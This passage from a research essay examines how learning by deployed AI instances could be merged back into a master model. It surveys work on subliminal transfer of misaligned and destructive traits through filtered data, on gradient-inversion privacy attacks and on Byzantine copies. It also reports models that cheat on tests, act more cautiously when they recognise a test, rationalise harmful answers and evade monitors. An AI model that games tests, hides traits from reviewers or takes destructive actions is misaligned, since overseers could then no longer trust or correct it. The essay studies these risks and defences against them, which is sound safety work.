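This objection is weak while one master is in service, because all its instances start from the same weights. It becomes serious when a developer replaces the master with a new model. The developer could still apply the old weight changes to the old master, have it repeat its jobs, and train the new model on the results. But that turns the weight changes into records, and it requires storing the old master and finding suitable tasks for it. Developers who expect frequent changes of base model have a good reason to keep the original records as well,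 where privacy allows it.

### What a delta can reveal

Someone who knows the starting weights can sometimes reconstruct the data behind an update. In very simple language models, the gradients show which words a user typed. In other models, the attacker can invent an example, calculate the update it would cause, compare this with the real update, and adjust the example until the two match. Researchers have recovered images and short pieces of text this way. The attack works best on an update from one training step on a few examples, and becomes harder when the update combines many steps. A hospital should still treat an adapter trained on patients' bills as sensitive.

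One standard protection is secure aggregation, which lets a server compute the total of many updates without seeing any one of them. In the earlier example, A's change was +0.3 and B's was +0.4. Suppose the copies privately agree on a random number, say 17.2. A adds it and sends 17.5, while B subtracts it and sends −16.8. The server can't work out either change from these numbers, but they add up to 0.7, so the average is still 0.35. With only two copies, B could subtract its own change from the total and find A's, so the method needs many participants. Practical versions must also handle phones that disconnect halfway through.

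Even a total can reveal something about an unusual contributor. Developers can therefore limit the size of each update and add random noise to the total, so that the result would look much the same whether or not any one person had taken part. This guarantee, stated formally, is called differential privacy. More noise gives more privacy but makes the model less accurate. The loss is greatest for rare lessons, because a fact that only one instance learned looks much like the private details the noise is meant to hide. The size limit also helps safety by restricting how far one bad instance can move the master in a single round.

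Secure aggregation, by contrast, makes safety checks harder, because it would hide a planted copy's delta as well as the hospital's. If 1,000 instances return their deltas this way, the master's keepers receive only the sum. They can test a master built from that sum, but they can't examine the delta from the patent-searching instance or compare it with the others. They also can't set that instance's λ to zero later, because they never had its delta.

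The keepers could compromise by aggregating deltas in groups. With 20 groups of 50, they could test each group's total separately and narrow a fault down to 50 instances, but each hospital's delta would be combined with only 49 others instead of 999. Smaller groups would make faults easier to trace, but also make private data easier to infer. A company that runs every instance in its own data centre, on data it is allowed to read, doesn't face this choice. It can collect each delta separately and keep the records too, but it then loses the privacy advantage that led Google to train on phones.

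## The case for combining records, weight changes and tests

A company that holds both records and weight changes can use them to return different things to the master. The fact that a hospital's billing table has wrong dates before March can go back as a sentence, and a routine for correcting the dates can go back as a short program. A sense of which claims look wrong may be impossible to write down, so it might have to go back as a weight change. On this view, neither channel is trustworthy by itself, and the company should test the new master whatever went into it. The parts of this arrangement come from separate lines of research, most of which had other goals.

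### Facts as text, skills as programs

In *OpenKAGE*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) sorted what agents learned, by kind, as they played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, make tools and try to survive. Groups of three agents played in separate copies of one world for 30 game days. Each dawn, every agent reviewed its day. It kept private whatever concerned only its own game, such as where it had left a chest, and shared the rest as written lessons or short programs called skills.

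Every two days, a language model merged the written lessons from all three agents. It combined duplicates, noted which lessons several agents had confirmed, and checked whether two conflicting lessons might both be true under different conditions, such as day and night. Each program reached the other agents unchanged, with a count of its successes and failures, and only the agent that wrote it could revise or withdraw it. Yuan and colleagues treated lessons and programs differently because an agent reads a lesson but runs a program, and rewording a program could break it. A weight change acts on the model directly, so by the same reasoning it should also be passed on without merging, which would alter it.

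With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the underlying model, the agents died an average of 16.2 times each, compared with 27.9 for agents with no lasting memory. Six of the 30 obtained obsidian, a material that takes a long chain of steps to get, while none of the agents without memory did. Between 62% and 65% of the skills that agents used came from another agent. The library also reduced deaths from 25.7 to 19.7 per agent in a new group running a weaker model.

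Sharing explains only part of this. When the researchers let agents keep their memories but not share them, deaths rose only to 17.4, though just two agents obtained obsidian. When agents shared their written lessons unmerged, none obtained it. The numbers are small and come from a single Minecraft world, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from ten runs per condition which component mattered.

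OpenKAGE supports sorting by content, but it changes no weights, so it doesn't test the part of the plan that uses weight changes. The OpenKAGE paper points out that methods that pool weights leave no record to inspect. However, OpenKAGE can't capture any skill that an agent can't put into words or code. Its success counts are also weaker evidence than they look, because a program counts as successful if it finishes without an error. A billing program that produced the wrong total every time could still count as successful.

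### Answers to a common set of questions

An instance that learns by changing its weights can also pass on what it learned without sharing them. In federated distillation, the operators put the same questions to every instance, average the answers, and train the master to give the averaged answers. Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, compared this method with federated averaging when some instances are faulty or hostile.

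Under plain averaging, one bad copy can do unlimited damage. If copy B in the earlier one-weight example had returned 18.7 instead of 1.4, the new master would have had w = 10. A copy that has access to what the others sent can set the master's weights to any values, no matter how many honest copies there are.

An answer offers much less room. In a classification task, it is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Two answers are furthest apart when each puts all its probability on a different option, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do, and the distance between those is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41. Adding more options doesn't increase it. If a share α of the copies is faulty, Roux and colleagues show that the error in the master's gradient is at most

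√2 · C · α,

where C depends on the master's current weights and the questions. With one faulty instance in 1,000, that is about 0.0014C. The faulty copy's influence is also indirect, since it can change what the master trains on but can't write to the master's weights. The group proved that training on the mixed answers still brings the master near a solution of the problem that the honest copies' answers alone would have set.

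They then trained image classifiers with 20 copies over ten rounds. With weight averaging, accuracy collapsed when two copies sent random noise instead of their weights. With distillation, accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 76.9% when nine copies gave random labels. The comparison slightly favors distillation because the averaging server didn't limit the size of updates, which would have reduced the effect of such a crude fault.

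Distillation's accuracy fell to 45.9% when the nine copies coordinated to give the most misleading answers they could. The researchers' defence, which gives less and less influence to copies whose answers keep standing out, brought it back to 79.2%. But faulty copies can get around that defence by keeping their answers within the range of the honest ones. On a harder task with 100 kinds of image, this cut accuracy from 66.8% to 46.4% even with the defence in place.

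All the copies in these experiments learned from the same kind of data. Roux and colleagues note that when copies' data differ, it becomes harder to tell a hostile update from an unusual but valuable one. This problem would arise constantly when merging updates from a thousand instances doing different jobs. The limit on influence also applies to a copy whose update is correct, so the other 999 would outweigh a fact that only the hospital instance has learned.

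Finding suitable questions is also difficult. The image experiments used a public collection of the same kind of pictures that the copies had studied. For a month of office work, someone would have to write questions that bring out what each instance learned, which is hard without knowing what that was. Anything the questions miss would not reach the master model. But reviewers could compare 1,000 answers to the same question side by side, which neither records nor deltas allow.

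### Adapters that stay separate

Operators could keep each instance's learning in an adapter and never merge it into the master. For example, they would attach an adapter trained on patent work only for patent work, and could delete it if it turned out to be faulty.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) proposes something similar. Developers would separate "stable" components, which hold a model's safety behaviour, from "plastic" ones, which learn in use. There would also be a limit on how far a deployed model may move from the version that evaluators tested, with automatic retesting if it exceeds that limit. The essay says that neither idea is fully developed, and that in current models the weights responsible for safety are not separate from those responsible for skill. Storing an adapter in its own file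 doesn't separate them, because an attached adapter can affect everything the model does.

The sum of several adapters can also exceed the limit set for each one. A rank-16 adapter can change an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix in only 16 independent directions, but the sum of 1,000 such adapters could change it in all 8,192. Repeated merges cause a similar problem. If each merge may move the master one unit from the previous version, 50 merges could move it 50 units. The keepers should therefore measure the distance from the last version they tested thoroughly.

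Small changes can still have broad effects on a model's character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a result by Drake and Eberstadt, who trained a model with 32 billion weights on insecure computer code. Training through a low-rank adapter brought out a generally misaligned persona, while training all the weights on the same data did not. This is a single comparison, which the 2026 paper did not repeat, but it is a reason not to assume that a small adapter is safe.

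The main drawback of this design is that copies don't share what they learn. A copy without the patent adapter learns nothing from the patent instance, and giving every copy all 1,000 adapters means merging them after all. Separate adapters therefore make most sense for specialized work, or for a trial period before a merge.

### Deltas that the keepers can recompute

The keepers could also refuse any delta that comes without the data and training log behind it. Jia and colleagues proposed such a log in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model. As *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes it, the check works like this:

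1. During training, the instance saves its weights at intervals, along with the examples and settings it used for each step.
2. A verifier loads one set of saved weights, θt, and repeats the next step on the logged examples, xt.
3. The verifier measures the distance d between the result and the next weights in the log, θt+1. The step passes if d(θt+1, g(θt, xt)) ≤ ε, where g is the training step and ε is a small tolerance for reproduction error.

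*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper about enforcing rules on large training runs, explains that the data, the settings and the random seed (the number that fixes the run's random choices) almost completely determine the final weights. A verifier who could confirm that a log of all three was genuine would therefore know what the model had learned from.

Ruling out fakes is hard because different data can produce the same change. In the one-weight example, copy A moved by +0.3 after a one-document job that took four hours, but a two-document job that took three and a half hours would have moved it by the same amount. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) calls this forgeability. Someone can replace the real examples in a log with others and keep the updates almost identical. A log that passes the check therefore shows that the listed data could have produced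 the delta, but other data may have produced it instead.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried to close this gap. In one of their methods, the trainer commits to a random seed in a way the verifier can check. Another method uses a model's tendency to temporarily overfit examples it has just seen to help check whether it trained on a given example. In their experiments, these methods caught all the attacks then known from research on proof of learning.

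If each instance in the running example saved its full weights 100 times, its log would take up 20 terabytes, and the logs for all 1,000 instances would take up 20 petabytes. Saving only rank-16 adapters would cut the total to 80 terabytes. Replaying every step would repeat all the instances' training, so the keepers might as well train the master on the records. Spot checks take less compute but can miss false steps. If 5% of the steps in a log are false and the verifier replays 20 at random, the chance of catching at least one false step is about 64%.

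This design also loses the privacy that makes deltas attractive, because the hospital has to send its data with the delta. Even a completely accurate log shows only where a delta came from. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, warn that a small amount of training in one field can cause harmful behaviour far outside it, and that the training data alone may give little sign of this. To find out what a delta does, the keepers have to run a model that contains it.

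### Testing the master after every merge

Evaluators currently test a frozen model, and their results hold because users get that same model. The Oxford essay argues that this is no longer true when a model learns during deployment. It describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. People who object when it refuses a request usually turn out to have a good reason, so it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise test-like questions and answer those more cautiously. The original test results then no longer describe the assistant, even though nobody attacked it. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, likewise points out that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single unchanging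 model.

A master that changes only at merges avoids much of this problem. Its weights stay fixed between merges, so the keepers can test exactly what they are about to release. But instances that learn by changing their own weights still have the problem, and by the end of the month the hospital is working with a version that nobody has tested.

If a learning model is tested constantly, it may learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. Running the tests on a frozen copy and leaving those sessions out of the records can reduce this risk. The results could still influence later training, which is difficult to prevent because tests are meant to show what needs fixing.

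Thorough tests also slow learning down. Cursor releases a new Composer every few hours partly so that its training data comes from the version it is training. Jackson and colleagues say older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If tests took a week, whoever maintains the master would have to update it weekly or train it on data from an older version. A week of tests could still miss a dormant behaviour.

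### Character training before each release

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes repairing the model after each update with a small amount of character training, which teaches a model to keep to a particular set of values. Developers would do this before putting the model back into service, perhaps daily. The post cites Jackson and colleagues for the schedule, but Cursor's published cycle includes no character training, so that step is the post's own suggestion.

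Some repair seems necessary, because even harmless lessons can weaken a model's safety training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) further trained several models on 60,000 samples of educational material about chemistry. Attempts to trick the models into harmful answers succeeded about 2% of the time before this training and 20–60% of the time afterwards. Mixing in 3,000 samples from the original safety training, only one for every 20 chemistry samples, kept the rate at about 2%.

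Repairing a model may take even less effort. Zhang (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reports that a single safety example fully restored safety in five models that had lost it through further training, regardless of how many harmful examples they had seen. OpenAI found that retraining a misaligned model on correct information can push it back toward helpful behaviour. But if one example can restore a model's refusals, refusals may be a shallow part of its character, and restoring them may leave other changes in place. The repair may also not last. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes another experiment in which researchers could misalign a model again after realigning it, so the keepers would need to repeat the repair training at every merge.

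Character training is much less effective when the work itself rewards bad behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught an open model with about 20 billion weights a short constitution, with rules against causing harm and cheating on tests. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests of this kind, compared with 82% for a model without the character training. After 120 steps, the two models' rates were about equal. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on other questions during this training slowed the change, but its rate of harmful answers still reached 65%.

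The group also trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. The character-trained models learned to cheat too, and adding rewards for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating. They still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike the programming ones, so the character training kept some of its effect. These experiments gave character training before or during the training that rewarded cheating, whereas the LessWrong post proposes giving it afterwards, which may work better. But an instance that spends a month in a job that rewards overbilling is in much the same position as these models, and a short period of character training at the end would have to reverse a month of learning.

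Character training can also make the remaining faults harder to see. Before giving 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The model without character training did so before 34% of its harmful answers. Automated monitors also caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating on programming tasks. Keepers who adopt the proposal should therefore test the merged master both before and after character training, because faults are more likely to be visible before it.

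## Whether reviewing the records catches unintended traits

A reviewer can reject a record only because of something in it. The safety case for readable records therefore depends on an instance's bad dispositions leaving some trace in what it writes. Experiments since 2025 on subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through text that never mentions it, have shown that these dispositions may not leave a trace.

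### Learning to like owls from lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model (the "teacher") that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that wasn't a plain list in a fixed format, then trained a fresh copy of the same model (the "student") on the rest. The student was never given the owl instruction, but it became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

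*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 students trained on a teacher's numbers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the change.

The same thing happened with a misaligned teacher. Its students gave harmful answers after training on its numbers, even though the group had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It also happened when teachers wrote code or worked through mathematics problems step by step. For the mathematics, the group kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked well aligned, which is roughly how a careful curator would filter an instance's records. The misaligned teacher's students still became misaligned, while students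 of aligned teachers did not.

Cloud and colleagues then looked for the trait in the data. They asked language models to classify the examples, gave a model labelled examples to learn from, and read many examples themselves. None of this reliably revealed which trait the teacher had.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student were different models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in Nature, therefore says the effect requires the same base model or a "behaviourally matched" one.

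### Why imitation can copy an unmentioned trait

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the master has weights θ0 and learning has changed an instance's weights to θ0 + Δ. Let f(θ) be the numbers a model with weights θ outputs on the training prompts, and let J be the table of slopes of each output with respect to each weight at θ0.

1. If Δ is small, the instance's outputs differ from the master's by about JΔ.
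2. The keepers train the master to imitate the instance, which means reducing the error L = ½‖f(θ) − f(θ0 + Δ)‖². At θ0, the gradient of this error is about −JᵀJΔ.
3. One training step with step size η therefore moves the master by ηJᵀJΔ.
4. Multiplying this movement by Δ shows whether it goes toward the instance:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never takes the master away from the instance, whatever the prompts are about.

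A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how training on numbers can pass on a liking for owls. Its answer to a number prompt is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. An instance has come to like owls more, so its b is higher by 1, as are its answers to number prompts. The master trains to match those answers, and because a and b affect them equally, each weight rises by 0.5. The master now has half the instance's extra liking for owls, although it has seen only numbers. A different base model might answer number prompts with a − b. Training it on the same data would raise its answers by increasing a and lowering b, so it would like owls less.

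The calculation makes the strong assumptions that both models start from the same weights, that Δ is small, and that the master takes a single small step of ordinary gradient descent. It also assumes that the master sees the instance's full output, whereas a transcript contains only the words the instance sampled. Even so, training on sampled words still moves the master toward the instance on average. But the result gives only the direction of the master's movement, not its size. If the instance's changes barely affect its answers to the prompts in the records, ‖JΔ‖² is close to zero and little of the change transfers to the master.

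Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem along these lines, with the same condition about the starting weights. They also tested the effect on a small network for reading handwritten digits. The student was never trained on images of digits or on the outputs used to classify them, but it learned to classify digits by imitating the teacher's other outputs.

Every instance in the running example starts as an exact copy of the master, so retraining the master on their records meets the condition under which subliminal learning is strongest. The transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o suggests a master could still pick up traits from records written by copies of an earlier version. Patel's self-distillation fits the calculation particularly well because the master trains on the experienced copy's full table of probabilities.

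Useful skills can also transfer this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was better at counting letters in words wrote answers to ordinary instructions. A student with the same base model, trained on those answers, reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters in the strongest set-up, compared with 26.6% for a control student. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, gained nothing. So some of what an instance learns may reach the master even if nobody wrote it down, and the keepers would have trouble blocking unwanted traits without also losing useful ones.

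Each of these students learned from one teacher with a strong trait. If one copy in 1,000 likes owls, only about 0.1% of the master's training data comes from it, and the other copies' unrelated quirks should partly cancel out. A disposition that all the copies share is probably a bigger danger. For example, if they all spent a month in jobs that reward overbilling, they would all push the master the same way.

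### How numbers can carry a preference

The owl-loving teacher doesn't quite fit the calculation, because its instructions changed but its weights didn't, so Δ was zero. The same is true of an instance that keeps its lessons in notes. Researchers have proposed several explanations for how such a teacher passes on a trait.

Simon Schrodi and colleagues (ICLR 2026) looked for the parts of the data that carry the trait. According to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026), they had teachers with different favourite animals always choose the most likely next token. The resulting lists were nearly identical, except at a few places where one teacher would write a different digit from another. Excluding these "divergence tokens" from training largely prevented the trait from transferring.

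Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explained what the student learns from such data. As a language model reads, it represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list to them, called a steering vector, can push the model toward a particular behaviour. The group compared the teacher's activations with and without the instruction to love cats, and took the average difference as the teacher's vector. When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote the training numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Students did acquire it when the group replaced the instruction with the vector.

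The students had developed a similar vector of their own. Undoing the students' change along that vector removed over half of the preference they had acquired. This account also explains why some traits don't transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the teacher's vector to the model had no effect on its stated favourite, and students of those teachers didn't pick up the preference either. Models from different families represent animals differently, which would explain why the vector has little effect on an unrelated student.

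*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) disputes part of this. When the researchers let a student learn only a steering vector, it picked up the trait from the data of a steered teacher but not from the data of a teacher that had been given an instruction. They conclude that students imitate the teacher's activations in finer detail than one vector can capture. On either view, the student is learning how the teacher works internally, which a person can't see by reading a list of numbers.

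Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured how the effect builds up. They gave each number list r, written in reply to prompt p, a score:

G = log P(r | biased instruction, p) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction, p)

The score is positive if the list is more likely to come from a model that loves owls. A biased teacher's lists must score above zero on average if its instruction changes what it writes at all, but any single list may score below zero. At the start of training, a list's score correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far the list moved the student toward the trait. The group then trained ten students on lists sorted by score. After 200 steps, the average score of a student's lists correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with the student's total movement toward the trait.

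Checking records individually may miss an unintended trait, because each record may have almost no effect even when thousands of them together clearly change the master model.

The same group also compared three model families. Each student scored 40,000 lists from a given teacher and trained on the 10,000 it rated most owl-like. The table shows the percentage of the time that students then named the owl.

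| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

The contrast was even larger for Qwen when the teacher was malicious. Qwen students gave harmful answers 45.2% of the time after training on lists from a malicious Qwen, but at most 0.4% of the time after training on lists from the other two models.

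### Adapters and matching prompts

Two studies suggest that subliminal learning is more fragile than the early results indicated. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained student models with adapters of different ranks. The effect was weak at very low ranks, peaked in the middle and faded at high ones. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. Training all the weights removed the effect. Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer when they trained all the weights in three open models. They also found that transfer required Adam or a similar optimizer, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

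If this holds for large models, keepers could reduce the risk by training all of the master's weights. But I wouldn't want the master's safety to depend on that.

The strongest early results came from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) agrees that adapters pass on a bias more strongly than full training does, but cites an experiment in which full training also passed on a bias when the teacher had been steered.

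Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appeared only when the student's instructions matched those used in its training. One student was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, under a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It named the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt, but only 0.9% of the time under a prompt that called it Qwen.

This makes the effect a less reliable way to spread a trait, but also makes the trait easier to miss. A master trained on billing records might show what it absorbed only when given the billing office's instructions. The keepers should therefore test it with the prompts in the records as well as their standard ones. Timing may matter too, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer can peak early and decline as training continues.

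### Agents that learned to delete

Favourite animals are a long way from the things that would worry a hospital. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a more relevant trait, a tendency to delete things when a reversible action would do. Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and had five stages:

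1. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right answer, such as removing a spam account.
2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or writing reports.
3. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, including "remov", "wipe" and "clean".
4. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the plans that were left.
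5. The group gave this student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, and recorded whether its first real action was destructive.

They repeated the training with three random seeds and ran 1,500 trials in total. They also trained two control students. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and the other from a teacher trained on the original 150 tasks with every destructive tool swapped for a reversible one. In a further test, the agents could look around before acting, and their actions took effect in a simulated system. The figures are percentages.

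| Model | Destructive first action, plan only | Destructive first action, simulated system | Simulated runs that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The controls show that some of the increase in the plan-only test did not come from the teacher's trait. All the teachers wrote terse plans, and students that copied this style committed to an action straight away. When agents could investigate first, the control students' first actions were much like the original model's, but the deleting teacher's student remained 20 points above the reversible-action control.

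Dang and colleagues then added a reviewer, a larger model (Qwen2.5-14B) instructed to flag any plan that hinted at destroying or disposing of something, and to flag it if in doubt. In a small check, it caught all five destructive plans that contained none of the filter's keywords and passed all three harmless ones. On the filtered data, it removed one plan, a call to a tool that purges records. The paper gives the total reviewed as 1,200, though its own counts suggest that only 436 plans had survived the keyword filter. Students trained on what remained were destructive 41.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% before.

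That increase isn't evidence that the reviewer made things worse, because scores varied widely between training runs. The three students in the original test scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, and removing the single flagged plan raised the second student's score from 8.8% to 27.8%. The experiment therefore can't measure a small benefit from review, though it does show that the reviewer didn't solve the problem.

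Reading the surviving plans might even have reassured a person. They proposed less consequential actions than the reversible-action teacher's plans, so a student that copied only the visible choices should have become more cautious.

A reviewer who looked at the discarded plans would have had a much better chance of noticing the trait, because the deleting teacher kept proposing to delete things during routine work. The filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of that teacher's plans in the three runs, but at most three of 400 from either control teacher. With larger teachers of 14 and 32 billion weights, the filter removed much less of the output, and their students still acquired the trait.

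The filter itself may also have passed information to the student. It removed some kinds of task more often than others, leaving between 22 and 52 of the original 60 prompts, and the student might have learned something from which prompts remained. A reviewer could approve every remaining plan and miss this, because the pattern appears only across the whole collection. The group couldn't establish how the student acquired the trait.

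A Llama teacher also seemed to affect a Qwen student, which was destructive 25.5% of the time, up from 16.2%. Copying the terse style could account for this increase of 9.3 points, which is smaller than the 15.2 points that random-task training added to the Llama student. The result therefore may not contradict the work on different base models, although it appears to.

Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only when a trigger phrase was present. Its students didn't inherit the habit, with changes of one point or less in every run. The group cautions that this teacher had learned its habit less strongly, since only half its training examples were destructive. *Beyond Owls* reports that behaviours tied to a trigger, called backdoors, can transfer, so the lack of transfer here shouldn't reassure keepers much.

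### Tracing a trait to particular records

If reading doesn't reveal which records carry a trait, the keepers could try to calculate it. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour, without considering what the example is about. Weckbecker and colleagues tested three versions on three open models. The best, EK-FAC, scores a training example z for a behaviour q as

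score = gzᵀ H⁻¹ gq,

where gz is the gradient of the error on the example, gq is the gradient on sample answers that show the behaviour, and H describes how sharply the error curves in each direction. A high score means that learning the example also makes the behaviour more likely.

This worked well for a student that had picked up a preference for dogs. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% of tokens produced the full preference, and discarding the highest-scoring lists brought the preference below the original model's level. The separation was much weaker for elephants in the same model. When the group scored whole examples instead of tokens, the results depended heavily on the model, and in one of the three models the method found almost nothing except in the case of dogs. The group found no consistent explanation for the differences.

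Divergence tokens were usually a better guide at the level of single tokens. But finding them requires comparing the teacher with others that have different traits, and the people who maintain a master model won't usually have instances that differ only in the trait they are looking for.

Attribution has a similar limitation. Someone has to supply sample answers that show the behaviour, so a company can search only for traits it already suspects, such as overbilling. Even then, it may search for slightly the wrong trait, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for one colour could raise a student's preference for a similar colour more than for the original.

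The method is probably most useful after a test has found something wrong. The keepers could then use the master's bad answers as the sample and rank the records by score, which would give them a better starting point than a random selection.

### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, tried to remove the need for a suspect. Their method, STIFLE, assumes that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes in much the same way, while the skills it uses vary from task to task. They train a separate copy of the base model on each of several kinds of data from one teacher, and compare the resulting weight deltas. The estimated direction of the trait is

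û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average delta and S measures how much the deltas vary in each direction. Dividing by the variation favours changes that appear consistently.

Suppose three deltas have trait parts of 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8, and skill parts of 8, 2 and 5. The averages are 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the average delta mostly reflects skill. But the variance is only 0.02 for the trait and 6 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.83 for the skill, so the estimate now reflects the trait almost entirely.

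The group tested this on ten tasks, including number lists, computer code, lists of names and summaries of news stories. Students picked up animal preferences in all ten, despite keyword filters and a check by GPT-4.1. The news summaries are the closest to an instance's work records, and students trained on them almost always came to love whales, but none came to love giraffes.

For each task, the researchers estimated the trait from the other nine tasks and subtracted it from that task's delta. In their reported results, subtracting a suitable amount removed the preference without reducing performance on the task. Changing the delta much further along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. This gives the keepers a way to identify the trait without guessing first.

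STIFLE always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. A skill that the teacher uses equally in every task could look like a disposition. STIFLE would also miss a trait that shows up in only some kinds of work. The tests covered only animal preferences in one model with 7 billion weights and rank-8 adapters, and Egan and colleagues leave traits that depend on a condition to future work.

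This method is an odd way to defend the records channel, because it finds the trait in weight changes after people have failed to find it in the text. The keepers would need 10,000 additional training runs to check each of 1,000 instances on ten kinds of work. Pooling the instances would take far fewer runs, but would mainly reveal traits they have in common.

Other defences act during training. Liu and colleagues penalized a student whenever it moved too far along a known trait's direction. This cut harmful answers from 29.5% to 6.4% with almost no loss of performance on the main task, but whoever runs the training has to know which trait to watch for. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) favours "liminal training", which discourages the student from straying from the original model's outputs. It reduced the transfer of traits while keeping much of what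 the student was meant to learn. This method doesn't require knowing the trait in advance, but it may also keep the master from learning things it should.

### What reviewers can catch

Review still catches many ordinary problems. A filter can remove a plan to delete patients' files, and Dang and colleagues' reviewer recognized destructive plans that avoided the obvious words. Reviewers can also find false lessons, as Ray and Goyal did among their models' game rules, and bad incentives, like the one that led Composer to avoid edits. In each case, the fault was in the text or the reward, where a person could find it.

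Reviewers can also look for patterns across records, such as one instance that triggers the filter far more often than the rest, so they should keep the rejected material even though they won't train on it. None of this fully protects against someone trying to deceive them, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that deliberately poisoned data can survive filtering.

Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks to detect traits that leave no visible sign. Testing the instance before using its records seems especially worthwhile, because a strong disposition is probably easier to detect in the instance than in a master that has absorbed a weaker version. An instance that passes could still have a trait the tests don't cover.

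### Rewriting the records

The keepers could have the master rewrite each record before training on it. The words would then come from a model without the instance's weight changes. This makes Δ zero in the earlier calculation, so imitating the rewritten text shouldn't move the master toward the instance.

The master has to read the record to rewrite it, and reading it could itself pass on a trait. Weckbecker and colleagues cite experiments in which a model picked up a teacher's trait just from having the teacher's data in its prompt. A master that reads an owl-loving instance's transcript might therefore write somewhat like an owl-loving model, and training on what it writes could make the change permanent.

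The available tests of paraphrasing aren't encouraging. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* found that students still acquired the trait from paraphrased data in many configurations. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) examined a related danger, in which the model doing the rewriting has the trait. The researchers scored each paraphrase for fidelity to the original's content and sentiment, but a bias could still get through. A master with a bad disposition could therefore add it to records that were free of it, even if its rewrites were faithful.

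Having an unrelated model do the rewriting looks more promising, since traits rarely pass between different base models. But the facts, their order and the choice of what to include would still come from the instance. The other model could also introduce mistakes, which reviewers would need to check for.

### Keeping only observations and outcomes

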